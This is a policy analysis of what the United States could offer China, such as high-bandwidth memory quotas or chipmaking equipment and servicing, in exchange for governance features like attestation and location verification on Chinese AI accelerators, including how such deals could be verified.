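# What could induce China to build governance features into its own AI chips

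## What China would be asked to build, and what makes a bargain credible

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H200 and Huawei's Ascend 910C, are chips built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of them working together for months, and thousands of chips in a building are easier to find and count than software. Many proposals for international rules on AI therefore start with the hardware. They ask chipmakers to add governance features, also called hardware-enabled mechanisms. These are functions in the chip, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) or its enclosure that let someone check or limit what the owner does with the chip.

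Most work on chip governance features concerns American chips. Nvidia and AMD design these chips, and Washington can attach conditions to their export licenses. But China increasingly makes its own accelerators, above all Huawei's Ascend line, and the US government cannot order Huawei to change its designs. Chinese chips will include governance features only if Beijing wants them or gets something in return. It is unclear what Beijing could be offered and whether either government would keep its side of the bargain.

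### Three features

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity, its software or the work it has done. The factory seals a private key inside the chip and registers the matching public key. To check the chip, a verifier sends it a random number. The chip measures the firmware it has loaded, signs that measurement together with the number, and returns the result. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the answer came from that chip and was not altered on the way, and the random number stops the owner from replaying an old answer. Google already uses hardware of this kind to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025)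 describes a more ambitious version in which the chip logs traces of its activity, so that a verifier can compare them with what the owner declared.

Location verification checks that a chip is roughly where its owner says it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a ping and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after ten milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but cannot make it look closer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the private key as the weak point, because whoever extracts it can have another device answer from the right place. CNAS had smuggling in mind, where the ping proves that an Nvidia chip is not in China. For a Huawei chip, the check would instead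 have to show that an accelerator declared at a data centre in Guizhou is still near there, which requires a nearby server that both sides trust.

The third example is a limit that the chip enforces on itself. One variety caps the speed at which a group of chips can exchange data with the outside. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with full-speed connections inside the group and very little bandwidth beyond it. That is enough for the text going in and out of a chatbot, but too little for the gradients, the corrections that chips in a large training run must keep sending one another. Another variety, which CNAS also describes, is the offline licence. The chip meters its own work and slows down or stops when it has used up its licence, so the issuer can stop it by not granting a new one. A draft treaty by researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation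 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes further and would let an Executive Council remotely disable chips whose compliance it cannot verify.

Only some of this exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies most of the mechanisms that are highly feasible today as monitoring or administrative enforcement. Those that a treaty would need most (metering of computation on the chip, proof of what a training run did, and hardware off-switches) are still in research and development. CNAS concedes that the designers of the commercial versions did not plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip.

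That limit is more serious for Chinese chips, since the manufacturer and the suspected cheat would answer to the same government. China would therefore have to accept much more than a new circuit. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) set out what their proposed flexHEG would require. The flexHEG is a tamper-resistant unit with its own processor that checks or enforces agreed rules on an AI chip. They want cameras and resident representatives of the rival blocs in every plant involved, an independent party to test each of the special processors, and a close examination of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. At that rate, they calculate, a batch of 1,000 doctored devices has a 63 percent chance of being caught. The added hardware might cost 5 or 10 percent of the chip, figures they use as an illustration. Beijing would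 probably find it harder to accept foreigners inside the plants that make one of the country's scarcest industrial products.

### Why rules for American chips leave a gap

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that a control regime has to cover any place with enough capacity to break an agreement. Features on American chips alone don't meet this requirement once a country can train the forbidden model on other hardware.

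Exemptions from US export controls, the usual incentive proposed for governance features, would not motivate Chinese chipmakers. CNAS recommends that the US Commerce Department define a set of security and governance features and exempt chips that carry them from new export restrictions. This gives Nvidia a reason to install them but not Huawei, which sells in China whether or not Washington approves. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a 2026 essay, argues that adoption, more than technical feasibility, holds hardware governance back. The companies whose participation it describes as the hard part are Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and AMD, none of which is a mainland Chinese firm. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who led US–China AI policy in President Biden's National Security Council, describes two separate production ecosystems,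 one for American chips, made largely in Taiwan, and one for Chinese chips, which Chinese firms design and make at home.

If China did not build governance features into its chips, inspectors could instead measure a data centre's power use and network traffic from outside the chips. Baker and colleagues think some of the measuring devices could be added to existing chips that lack security of their own. Koopmanschap and Barten call it an open question whether these methods cover every case. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese data centres, so this approach would still require Beijing's agreement.

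### What China makes now

Chinese companies already supply much of their home market, measured by number of chips. The research firm IDC put shipments in China at 2.008 million accelerators in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026), a Reuters story. Nvidia still led with 678,000, or 34 percent, down 44 percent in a year. Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 percent, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 percent, and the chip designer Cambricon had 5 percent, or roughly 100,000 chips.

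TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, forecasts that Chinese suppliers led by Huawei and Cambricon will hold nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). It expects foreign suppliers' share to fall to 21 percent, from 34 percent in 2025. This is hard to reconcile with an IDC count that gives Nvidia alone 34 percent, though most of the gap may come from the two firms measuring different things over different periods. Other analysts expect Chinese suppliers to reach 90 percent of the domestic market for AI accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

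Chip counts overstate China's position, though, because the chips are weaker. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek concluded that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. In June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best.

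Volume is the other constraint. According to *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, a comment from MERICS, the Berlin institute for China studies, all Chinese AI chip companies depend on the capacity of one manufacturer, SMIC, whose projected output covers a fraction of domestic demand. SMIC is the only Chinese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs) that mass-produces processors on a 7-nanometre process. In the second quarter of 2026 it had a monthly capacity of 1.1 million wafers, in 8-inch equivalents, and ran at 93.7 percent of it, according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand* (2026). That total covers all of SMIC's products, including power-management parts, so it doesn't show how many wafers go to accelerators. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, regard the 7-nanometre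 lines as a more immediate constraint than design skill. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds an accelerator's processor, also limits production.

Estimates that account for both the quality and the number of chips put China's output of AI computing power at a very small share of that of the United States. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit of 2026, estimated that China would produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms that year. Feith cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million from the United States, or 1 to 2 percent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia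 alone in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and about 1 percent through 2028 with only Chinese-made memory.

McGuire wants tighter export controls, and a small number supports his argument that the controls work, but IDC's shipment figures also suggest a small number. Doubling Huawei's 572,000 to estimate a full year and dividing by Feith's factor of five to eight gives the equivalent of 143,000 to 229,000 top Nvidia chips. That is between 2 and 3 percent of the American figure if the B300 is the right chip to compare against. The true value is probably lower, since Huawei's shipments include weaker models than its best.

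TechRadar's *Is the US afraid of Huawei?* relays more optimistic projections that Huawei could make millions of Ascend 910Cs by 2026. Output of all models together was on course for a little over one million in the first half of that year. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, reports record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion at SMIC and quotes industry observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible, whether Washington tightens its controls or relaxes them. Chinese buyers seem to agree. In a June Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 technology executives, cited in Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026), firms planned to spend 46 percent of their accelerator budgets on local chips over the next year, up from 30 percent.

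These claims are about who supplies China, and they can all come true while China's total computing power stays a small fraction of America's. This matters for any bargain because Beijing is short of computing power but depends less and less on foreign suppliers.

Even if China makes only 2 percent, its chips are worth covering in a treaty. The low end of the Institute for Progress range for Huawei's annual output is 62,000 B300-equivalents. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, about 10,000 H100-class chips, but may miss smaller ones. That many Huawei chips would fill more than six sites at that limit. Scher and Thiergart worry that sites of 5,000 chips could train a model together. A given dangerous capability also takes less hardware as chips and algorithms improve, so China could do more with its 2 percent each year.

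### An exchange that no government has offered

No government has publicly offered China anything in return for governance features on Chinese chips. Every such bargain is either a proposal by researchers or an inference from talks about something else.

The closest official step concerned American chips. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau asked for proposals under which chips with a built-in limit on training large models could be exempt from its restrictions, as CNAS recounts. China has linked AI safety to export controls at least once. At the May 2024 talks in Geneva, Chinese officials tied progress on safety to the removal of American chip controls, former Biden officials told the press. There is no sign that the Chinese officials offered to change any chips in return.

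The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes how the second Trump administration made the export controls negotiable in trade talks and, in August 2025, reversed a ban on sales of Nvidia's H20 and an AMD equivalent. In exchange, Washington took 15 percent of the revenue but did not ask for verification.

By the Washington summit of September 2026, AI risk and export controls had become separate subjects. China's foreign ministry listed eight results, including a dialogue on AI risks, but did not mention export controls. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the American side had taken export controls that are national security issues off the table, and that nobody had raised them in the AI talks in New York a few days earlier. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told The Korea Times that neither side would acknowledge progress on such matters because doing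 so would look like a concession at home. One side may therefore have sounded out the other in private, but there is no public evidence of this.

### Four questions for any offer

We can judge whether each possible inducement, such as memory, machine tools or tariff relief, is plausible by asking the same four questions.

1. Does Beijing want the thing on offer? Something that China needed badly in 2022 may be worth much less once a domestic supplier exists.
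2. Can Washington deliver it? Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation", and many in Congress agree. The Senate's defence bill now contains the Match Act, which would press Japan and the Netherlands to align more closely with American limits on chipmaking equipment. A president can promise relief that Congress then forbids.
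3. Can Washington withdraw it if China cheats? Supplies that arrive month by month can stop. A machine already running in Shanghai cannot easily come back, and know-how never does.
4. Can each side see that the other complies? The United States would have to check chips that it did not make, and China would have to check that the relief is real. McGuire thinks that verification of any deal that constrains China is impossible.

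The question of what Beijing wants has a simple form, the participation condition. China signs only if

B > C

where B is the value that Beijing puts on the benefit and C is everything the features cost it: hardware, lost speed, inspectors in its plants, and the risk that a rival learns to switch the chips off. For example, relief worth $10 billion to Beijing buys features that cost it $6 billion, and relief worth $5 billion does not.

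B shrinks if Beijing doubts that Washington will deliver. If Beijing sees only a 50% chance that Washington will keep its word, the $10 billion is worth $5 billion to it, and the deal fails even though no one's preferences have changed. Whether China keeps complying after it signs depends on a separate condition.

Aarne and Petrie model the decision to sign an agreement. They give an equal agreement the value 1. The value of staying out is the value of winning an AI race, multiplied by the chance of winning it and the chance that it does not end in catastrophe. In their main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. If the weaker side has a 20 percent chance of winning, staying out is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 to it, so it should sign at once without any inducement. In their account, the laggard may have to offer concessions to bring in a leader who expects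 to win.

China would still need an inducement because the 1 in the model assumes an agreement on equal terms. A deal that put checks on Chinese chips but left the American lead intact would be worth much less to Beijing, perhaps less than a small chance of catching up. McGuire believes that fear of falling further behind is the main driver of Chinese AI policy. If so, Beijing would refuse any deal that locks in the gap. An inducement has to make up the difference, either by narrowing the gap or by offering something else Beijing values.

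## Relaxing controls on high-bandwidth memory

Chinese officials have already asked Washington to relax controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so this offer would interest Beijing. Memory also suits a bargain because every new accelerator needs its own supply, which a seller can deliver in instalments and stop.

### How memory limits Ascend production

AI processors calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes processors that sit idle 90 percent of the time while they wait for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by widening the path between memory and processor.

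To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a manufacturer starts with dies, or small rectangles of patterned silicon, that hold DRAM, a computer's working memory. It etches vertical channels through the dies, fills the channels with metal and bonds the dies, often eight or twelve, into one stack. A packaging plant then mounts several stacks beside the processor on an interposer, a sheet of silicon with thousands of fine copper connections. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, has two large processor dies and eight stacks in one package, according to Epoch AI. Dylan Patel, who heads the research firm SemiAnalysis, has estimated that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip, according to CSIS.

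Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea held 50 percent of the market, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent. The figures come from Counterpoint Research, as reported in a Russian trade-press article, CNews' *Дерзкий новичок из Китая взялся за выпуск передовой памяти для ИИ-ускорителей* (2026).

Huawei relied on the same suppliers, mainly Samsung. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that China had obtained 13 million foreign HBM stacks, most of them before American controls took effect. It also estimated that SMIC could make enough processor dies in 2025 for a million Ascend 910Cs and almost half a million older 910Bs, but that Huawei would finish only 805,000 chips because it lacked memory. For 2026, it projected that Chinese-made HBM would support at most 300,000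 910Cs, compared with more than five million without the memory shortage.

Huawei shipped well over 300,000 chips in the first half of 2026, partly by using slower memory. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend chips for the year and thinks half are 950PRs, whose memory resembles the kind found in phones. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second, half as much as the older 910C. The memory shortage therefore now limits the speed of Huawei's chips as well as their number.

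### What the December 2024 control covers

Chinese firms could buy HBM in large volumes until the end of 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The bureau now requires a licence for any stack that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its area. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded that limit. For a stack of 110 square millimetres, the limit is 220 gigabytes per second, and each stack in a 910C delivers about 400. The bureau chose speed per area so that chipmakers could not get round the limit by using more small stacks.

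The rule also reaches Korean memory, because Samsung and SK Hynix use American equipment to make it. The bureau presumes that it will refuse a licence when the buyer's headquarters are in China, wherever the shipment is going. The bureau said that Chinese accelerators relied on imported HBM and that the control was meant to slow China's attempts to make such chips at home.

One weakness that matters for any later bargain was timing. The bureau announced the rule on 2 December but gave exporters until 31 December to comply, and Samsung shipped seven million stacks that month, by Patel and colleagues' count. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* also attributes China's stockpile to slow American fixes to the rules.

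The other weakness is that the rule covers only loose stacks. Once memory is inside a larger product, only the rules for that product apply. Patel and colleagues describe how firms such as CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with non-functional chips containing HBM. They believe this route has closed, though others may be open.

### The request of August 2025

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that Beijing wanted HBM controls relaxed as part of a trade deal. According to the newspaper, Beijing wanted this because the controls hamper Huawei and other Chinese companies in developing their own AI chips. Reuters' *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025) relayed the story, noting that it rested on unnamed sources. Neither the White House nor China's foreign ministry immediately commented.

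Patel and colleagues thought it significant that Beijing did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. RANE (2025), a risk-intelligence firm, pointed out that the 910B and 910C beat Nvidia's H20 in raw processing power but have less memory bandwidth.

An insider quoted in the Financial Times called such relief "a gift to Huawei and SMIC", according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025). Both companies would benefit, since more memory would let Huawei sell more chips and SMIC would make the processor dies for them. But any inducement has to benefit somebody in China, and the objection is decisive only if Washington gets nothing comparable in return. The reports mention no Chinese offer to put governance features on chips, and as of November 2026 Washington had not lifted its ban on HBM sales to China.

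### A metered supply

Patel and colleagues reckon that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, which works out at 8.1 stacks per chip. Eight is therefore the right number to plan with, and

1,000,000 stacks ÷ 8 = 125,000 chips.

If each 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, as DeepSeek's researchers concluded, the 910Cs built with a million stacks would equal 75,000 H100s. That is about 0.3 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Chips built with eight million stacks would equal 2.6 percent of Nvidia's shipments, but about two-thirds of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce that year.

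Not all the chips made with imported memory would be additional. Fifteen Chinese firms compete for SMIC's 7-nanometre lines, and Huawei might have too few processor dies to go with the new memory. Huawei would still gain, because the 950PR shares its processor die with the 950DT, a version with true HBM that moves 4 terabytes a second. With imported stacks, Huawei could make fast chips from dies that would otherwise go into slow ones.

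A conditional supply could work like this:

1. Huawei submits a chip design with the agreed features, such as attestation and location verification, and the verifiers test it.
2. A memory maker ships a first batch of one million stacks to a named packaging plant.
3. The verifiers check the finished chips, register each one's public key and count them.
4. The memory maker ships eight more stacks for every chip that passed. If only 100,000 pass, the next batch is 800,000.

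American law already has a similar rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* (2025) lets American and allied firms ship some slower stacks to packaging plants in China without applying for a licence. The chip's designer must buy the stacks directly, and the exporter must ship them straight to the plant. Unless an American or allied company runs that plant, the finished chips must go back to the exporter, who counts the stacks inside. If the count is off by more than 1 percent, shipments stop until the exporter explains the gap. The exporter must report any such gap still unexplained after 60 days.

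The exception does not allow memory for powerful accelerators, so an Ascend deal would need a new rule or special licences. Its counting procedure could be reused, but the 1 percent threshold would need reconsidering, because 1 percent of a million stacks is 10,000, enough for 1,250 chips. Some packages would also fail, and at a 5 percent failure rate, 50,000 stacks would leave the plant as scrap. The verifiers would have to collect the rejects, because otherwise Huawei could report good memory as waste.

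### Keeping the stacks out of other chips

Counting at the packaging plant would catch crude diversion, but someone could still strip the memory from a verified chip afterwards and mount it on another. Random checks would detect this fairly well, because a stripped chip cannot respond to an attestation request. If Huawei's customers had stripped 1 percent of the chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. This assumes that owners cannot pass off other devices as the stripped chips, which again depends on how well the private keys are protected.

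Substitution is much harder to prevent. Huawei could put every imported stack into chips with the governance features and use Chinese-made memory in chips without them. Patel and colleagues forecast that China will make two million stacks in 2026, enough for about 250,000 910Cs. If China also imported a million stacks, it would have 125,000 new chips with the features and 250,000 without, so two-thirds would be outside the system even though nobody had broken the agreement.

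The condition therefore has to cover all Chinese accelerators with HBM, whatever the origin of the memory. A rule for Huawei alone would not be enough, since the Chinese stacks could go to Cambricon or Alibaba instead. Under a national rule, verifiers would need to know how many stacks China makes, so they would need access to memory plants as well as packaging plants. China would also have to build governance features into 375,000 chips to get memory for 125,000.

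### How fast the offer loses value

China's best hope of making its own HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest DRAM maker. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described an early run of HBM3E, the fifth generation of HBM, with mass production possible in 2027. In October 2026 Reuters reported that CXMT would start limited production within two months even though only 20 to 30 percent of its stacks met the specification, compared with 70 percent at SK Hynix. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links the early start to China's memory shortage. According to CNews, a Reuters source said CXMT's HBM3E performs closer to SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3, while Samsung is already supplying HBM4.

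CXMT may quickly close its large yield gap with SK Hynix, because small improvements in each layer compound across a stack. If each of twelve layers is added successfully 97 percent of the time, 69 percent of stacks are good (0.97¹²). At 90 percent per layer, 28 percent are. In this simplified model, CXMT needs to raise its success rate per layer by only seven percentage points to match SK Hynix.

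CXMT has the money. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that the company made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of the year and aims to finish an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, worth at least $2.5 billion, by the end of 2026. But the article also says that no Chinese manufacturer can make HBM in volume. Nobody has confirmed production on a smaller line at XMC, a foundry in Wuhan. Epoch AI's estimate that CXMT and XMC would supply memory for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026 now looks optimistic.

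Huawei designs what it calls proprietary HBM but does not say who makes it. In March it launched a card with a 950PR chip and 112 gigabytes of this memory. Epoch AI doubts that it is HBM, because a picture that appears to show the 950PR has the memory modules too far from the processor.

Scarcity currently makes imported stacks more valuable. Epoch AI expects China's stockpile of foreign stacks to run out in 2026. In September, Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese chipmakers raised prices by 20 to 50 percent, which CNews links to the cost of HBM. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's monthly wafer starts for HBM to grow from 30,000 at the end of 2026 to 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. The table shows how this growth would affect a bargain over one million imported stacks a year. It scales the forecast of two million Chinese stacks in 2026 in proportion to wafer starts, assuming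 yield does not improve. It puts the cost of the governance features at 5 to 10 percent of a chip, Aarne and Petrie's illustrative range, and uses Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 for a 950DT.

| Year | Chips on Chinese memory | Extra chips on imported memory | Chips that must carry features | Hardware cost of the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 250,000 | 125,000 | 375,000 | $0.4–0.8 billion |
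| 2027 | 458,000 | 125,000 | 583,000 | $0.6–1.2 billion |
| 2028 | 833,000 | 125,000 | 958,000 | $1.0–1.9 billion |

The extra 125,000 chips would sell for $2.5 billion, out of which Huawei would have to pay for everything in them. In 2026 that would leave Beijing some gain to weigh against inspectors and the other burdens. By 2028 little gain would remain unless Washington offered several times as much memory. If CXMT is running a year late, as seems quite possible, every date in the table moves a year later. Epoch AI also expects the weakness of Huawei's processors to matter more, relative to memory, from 2028.

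### Whether either side could rely on it

Washington could change the rule without a new law, since the bureau made it by regulation and can grant licences case by case. Finding the stacks would be harder. SK Hynix told investors in the third quarter of 2026 that "demand is indeed overwhelming supply", according to Tom's Hardware. A million stacks sold to Huawei could otherwise have gone into 125,000 Blackwells, worth perhaps $5 billion at Epoch AI's price of $40,000 each, and Nvidia would object. Samsung sold to China when it was struggling to get its memory into Western accelerators, and it has less reason to now. Washington can permit a Korean company to sell but cannot easily make it do so. Older generations of HBM would be easier to spare, although they compete for the same DRAM capacity.

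One strength of memory as an inducement is that it is easy to withdraw. If China stopped cooperating, the next batch would not ship, and Huawei would have learned little about how to make HBM from the stacks it had used. The lesson from December 2024 is that a cutoff has to take effect at once, without a month's notice, and that batches should be small. If 250,000 stacks were delivered each quarter, China could break the deal and keep enough memory for about 31,000 chips.

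Beijing would worry that Huawei could redesign its chips and admit inspectors, only for a new American administration to cut off the memory supply. A reserve of memory stacks inside China would reassure Beijing, but each quarter's worth of reserve would delay the effect of an American cutoff by a quarter. Beijing might reasonably prefer to wait for CXMT to supply the memory instead.

Critics argue that the United States should keep the controls because of that dependence on CXMT. Patel and colleagues want no HBM shipped to China, because memory is the main limit on China's production of AI chips for the next few years. RANE expected relief to make Chinese chipmakers stronger competitors worldwide, and McGuire opposes loosening the controls generally. Their case against lifting the control outright is strong, since five million 910Cs a year would equal three million H100s, or 13 percent of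 Nvidia's expected output for 2026. Their case against a quota of one or two million stacks is weaker, because that would barely reduce the American lead.

The harder objection to a quota is verification. China could confirm that it was getting its memory by counting deliveries, but the United States would have to confirm that the features worked, that no other Chinese accelerators lacked them, and that CXMT was declaring all of its output. A small quota is safe for Washington because it gives China so little memory, but that also makes Beijing unlikely to open its memory plants to inspectors in return.

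## Access to chipmaking equipment and lithography

Huawei uses up memory as it builds chips, but a lithography machine, which prints a chip's circuits, keeps working for years after delivery, even if the deal that secured it collapses. These machines are also harder for China to replace than memory, because no Chinese company builds advanced ones in numbers close to what China has imported.

### How SMIC makes 7-nanometre-class chips

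Chipmakers build circuits in layers. For each layer they coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, shine light through a patterned mask, wash away part of the film and etch the silicon underneath. The wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern one exposure can print:

smallest line width = k × λ ÷ NA

Here λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus. The factor k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, use light of 193 nanometres and have a film of water between lens and wafer that raises NA to 1.35. Their limit is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10 nanometres. EUV machines are much harder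 to build because air and glass absorb the light, so the machines must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them.

The narrowest lines in a 7-nanometre-class chip are roughly 20 nanometres wide (the 7 is a generation name, not a measurement). Printing them 20 nanometres apart takes two DUV exposures. In the simplest version, SMIC prints every other line, etches the pattern, and then prints the missing lines in the gaps. The second pattern is hard to align with the first. If it lands 4 nanometres off, the gaps on either side of a line become 16 and 24 nanometres instead of 20. Small errors add up over many layers, and the extra exposures wear out the machines faster, according to VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”*, a Vietnamese article on the American controls. SMIC used the method for the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and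 now uses it for the Ascend 950.

Industry insiders put SMIC's yield, the share of usable chips on a wafer, at about 40 percent, half the usual 80, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. On a layer that needs two DUV exposures, SMIC would therefore need five exposures of a chip-sized area for each usable chip (2 ÷ 0.4). A plant that prints the same layer once with EUV at the usual yield would need 1.25. SMIC can partly compensate with more machines, but David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the newspaper that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with their current tools.

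### What the three governments control

American, Dutch and Japanese companies make most of the equipment that China cannot yet replace. Their governments agree on EUV but not on servicing.

| Government | Tools under control | Servicing at advanced Chinese plants |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Advanced deposition, etching, testing and measurement tools, plus foreign tools over which Washington claims jurisdiction | Forbids Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to do it |
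| Netherlands | All EUV machines since 2019; top-end DUV machines since 2023 | Lets ASML do it |
| Japan | Exports of lithography machines by Nikon and Canon need a licence | Lets Tokyo Electron do it |

American rules are strictest for plants that make logic chips below the 16- or 14-nanometre generation, DRAM below 18 nanometres, or flash memory with 128 layers or more, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* sets out. Washington has not substantively updated its equipment controls since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

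In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House bill, as introduced, covers every immersion DUV machine, whatever its performance, and the tools that etch and fill the vertical channels in stacked memory, which CXMT needs to make HBM. Allied governments would have 150 days from enactment to adopt matching controls, and American officials could extend that once by up to 90 days. After that, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls on foreign companies directly, on the ground that their machines contain American technology. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the deadline would be 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full extension.

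The bill would also end servicing at any plant that SMIC, CXMT, Huawei or two other named chipmakers have ever owned, or that manufactures at their direction. The bill's definition of servicing includes repairs, calibration, remote software updates, training and advice on adjusting the process.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee softened the act's treatment of one kind of etching tool but left the DUV restrictions intact. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that in early December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve adding the act to the final defence bill. Congress still had to vote on the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The Trump administration had not endorsed the act by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China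 export controls in defense bill* (2026).

### A ladder of offers

Washington and its allies could offer China three things, each worth more than the one before and harder to recover.

| Offer | What China would gain | How soon | Could the sellers take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare parts and servicing | More than 340 imported DUV machines keep running | At once | Yes, once China's stock of parts runs out |
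| More DUV machines | More 7-nanometre-class wafers, at the same poor yield | Months, for installation and tuning | Only by ending their servicing |
| EUV machines | Better yields and finer circuits than SMIC can now make | Years, since SMIC would have to develop a new process | Only by ending their servicing, and China would keep what it had learned |

Experts disagree most about the value of servicing. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at Chinese plants full-time to calibrate machines and replace parts. According to ChinaTalk, some experts think all the tools would stop working within a year without this help. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the act, expects Huawei's fleet to become obsolete within a few years.

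ChinaTalk is more sceptical that Chinese fabs would shut down within a year if ASML left. Most of the engineers who service the machines are Chinese and would stay in China, probably at a higher salary. Parts are the bigger problem. A DUV machine's laser wears out, and the usual suppliers of replacements are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. Beijing RSLaser could perhaps supply lasers instead, and unauthorised suppliers copy many other parts. That makes a complete shutdown within a year unlikely, but SMIC might still fail to hold its yield, because a 7-nanometre process with two or more exposures per layer tolerates little drift in a machine's adjustment.

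Additional DUV machines would let China make more chips, but not better ones. China already has a large stock of these machines. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). VietTimes counts 343 ASML machines in the country at the start of 2026, so ten more would add about 3 percent. Beijing might want more machines mainly to make ordinary chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and could not expand that production without new machines.

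Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines would let SMIC make more advanced chips than its deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can. They could also raise yields, and an increase from 40 to 80 percent would give Huawei twice as many working processors from the same wafers. Beijing would value EUV machines more than any other chipmaking equipment, but a deal over governance features in chips would not be nearly enough to persuade Washington to allow their sale.

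### How much Beijing wants foreign tools

Beijing is pushing Chinese chipmakers to buy fewer foreign tools. Reuters reported in December 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese authorities required chipmakers adding capacity to use at least 50 percent domestic equipment. The government had not published the rule, but companies had to show that they met it when they applied for approval to build or expand a plant. Officials relaxed it for advanced production lines because Chinese suppliers could not yet provide all the tools.

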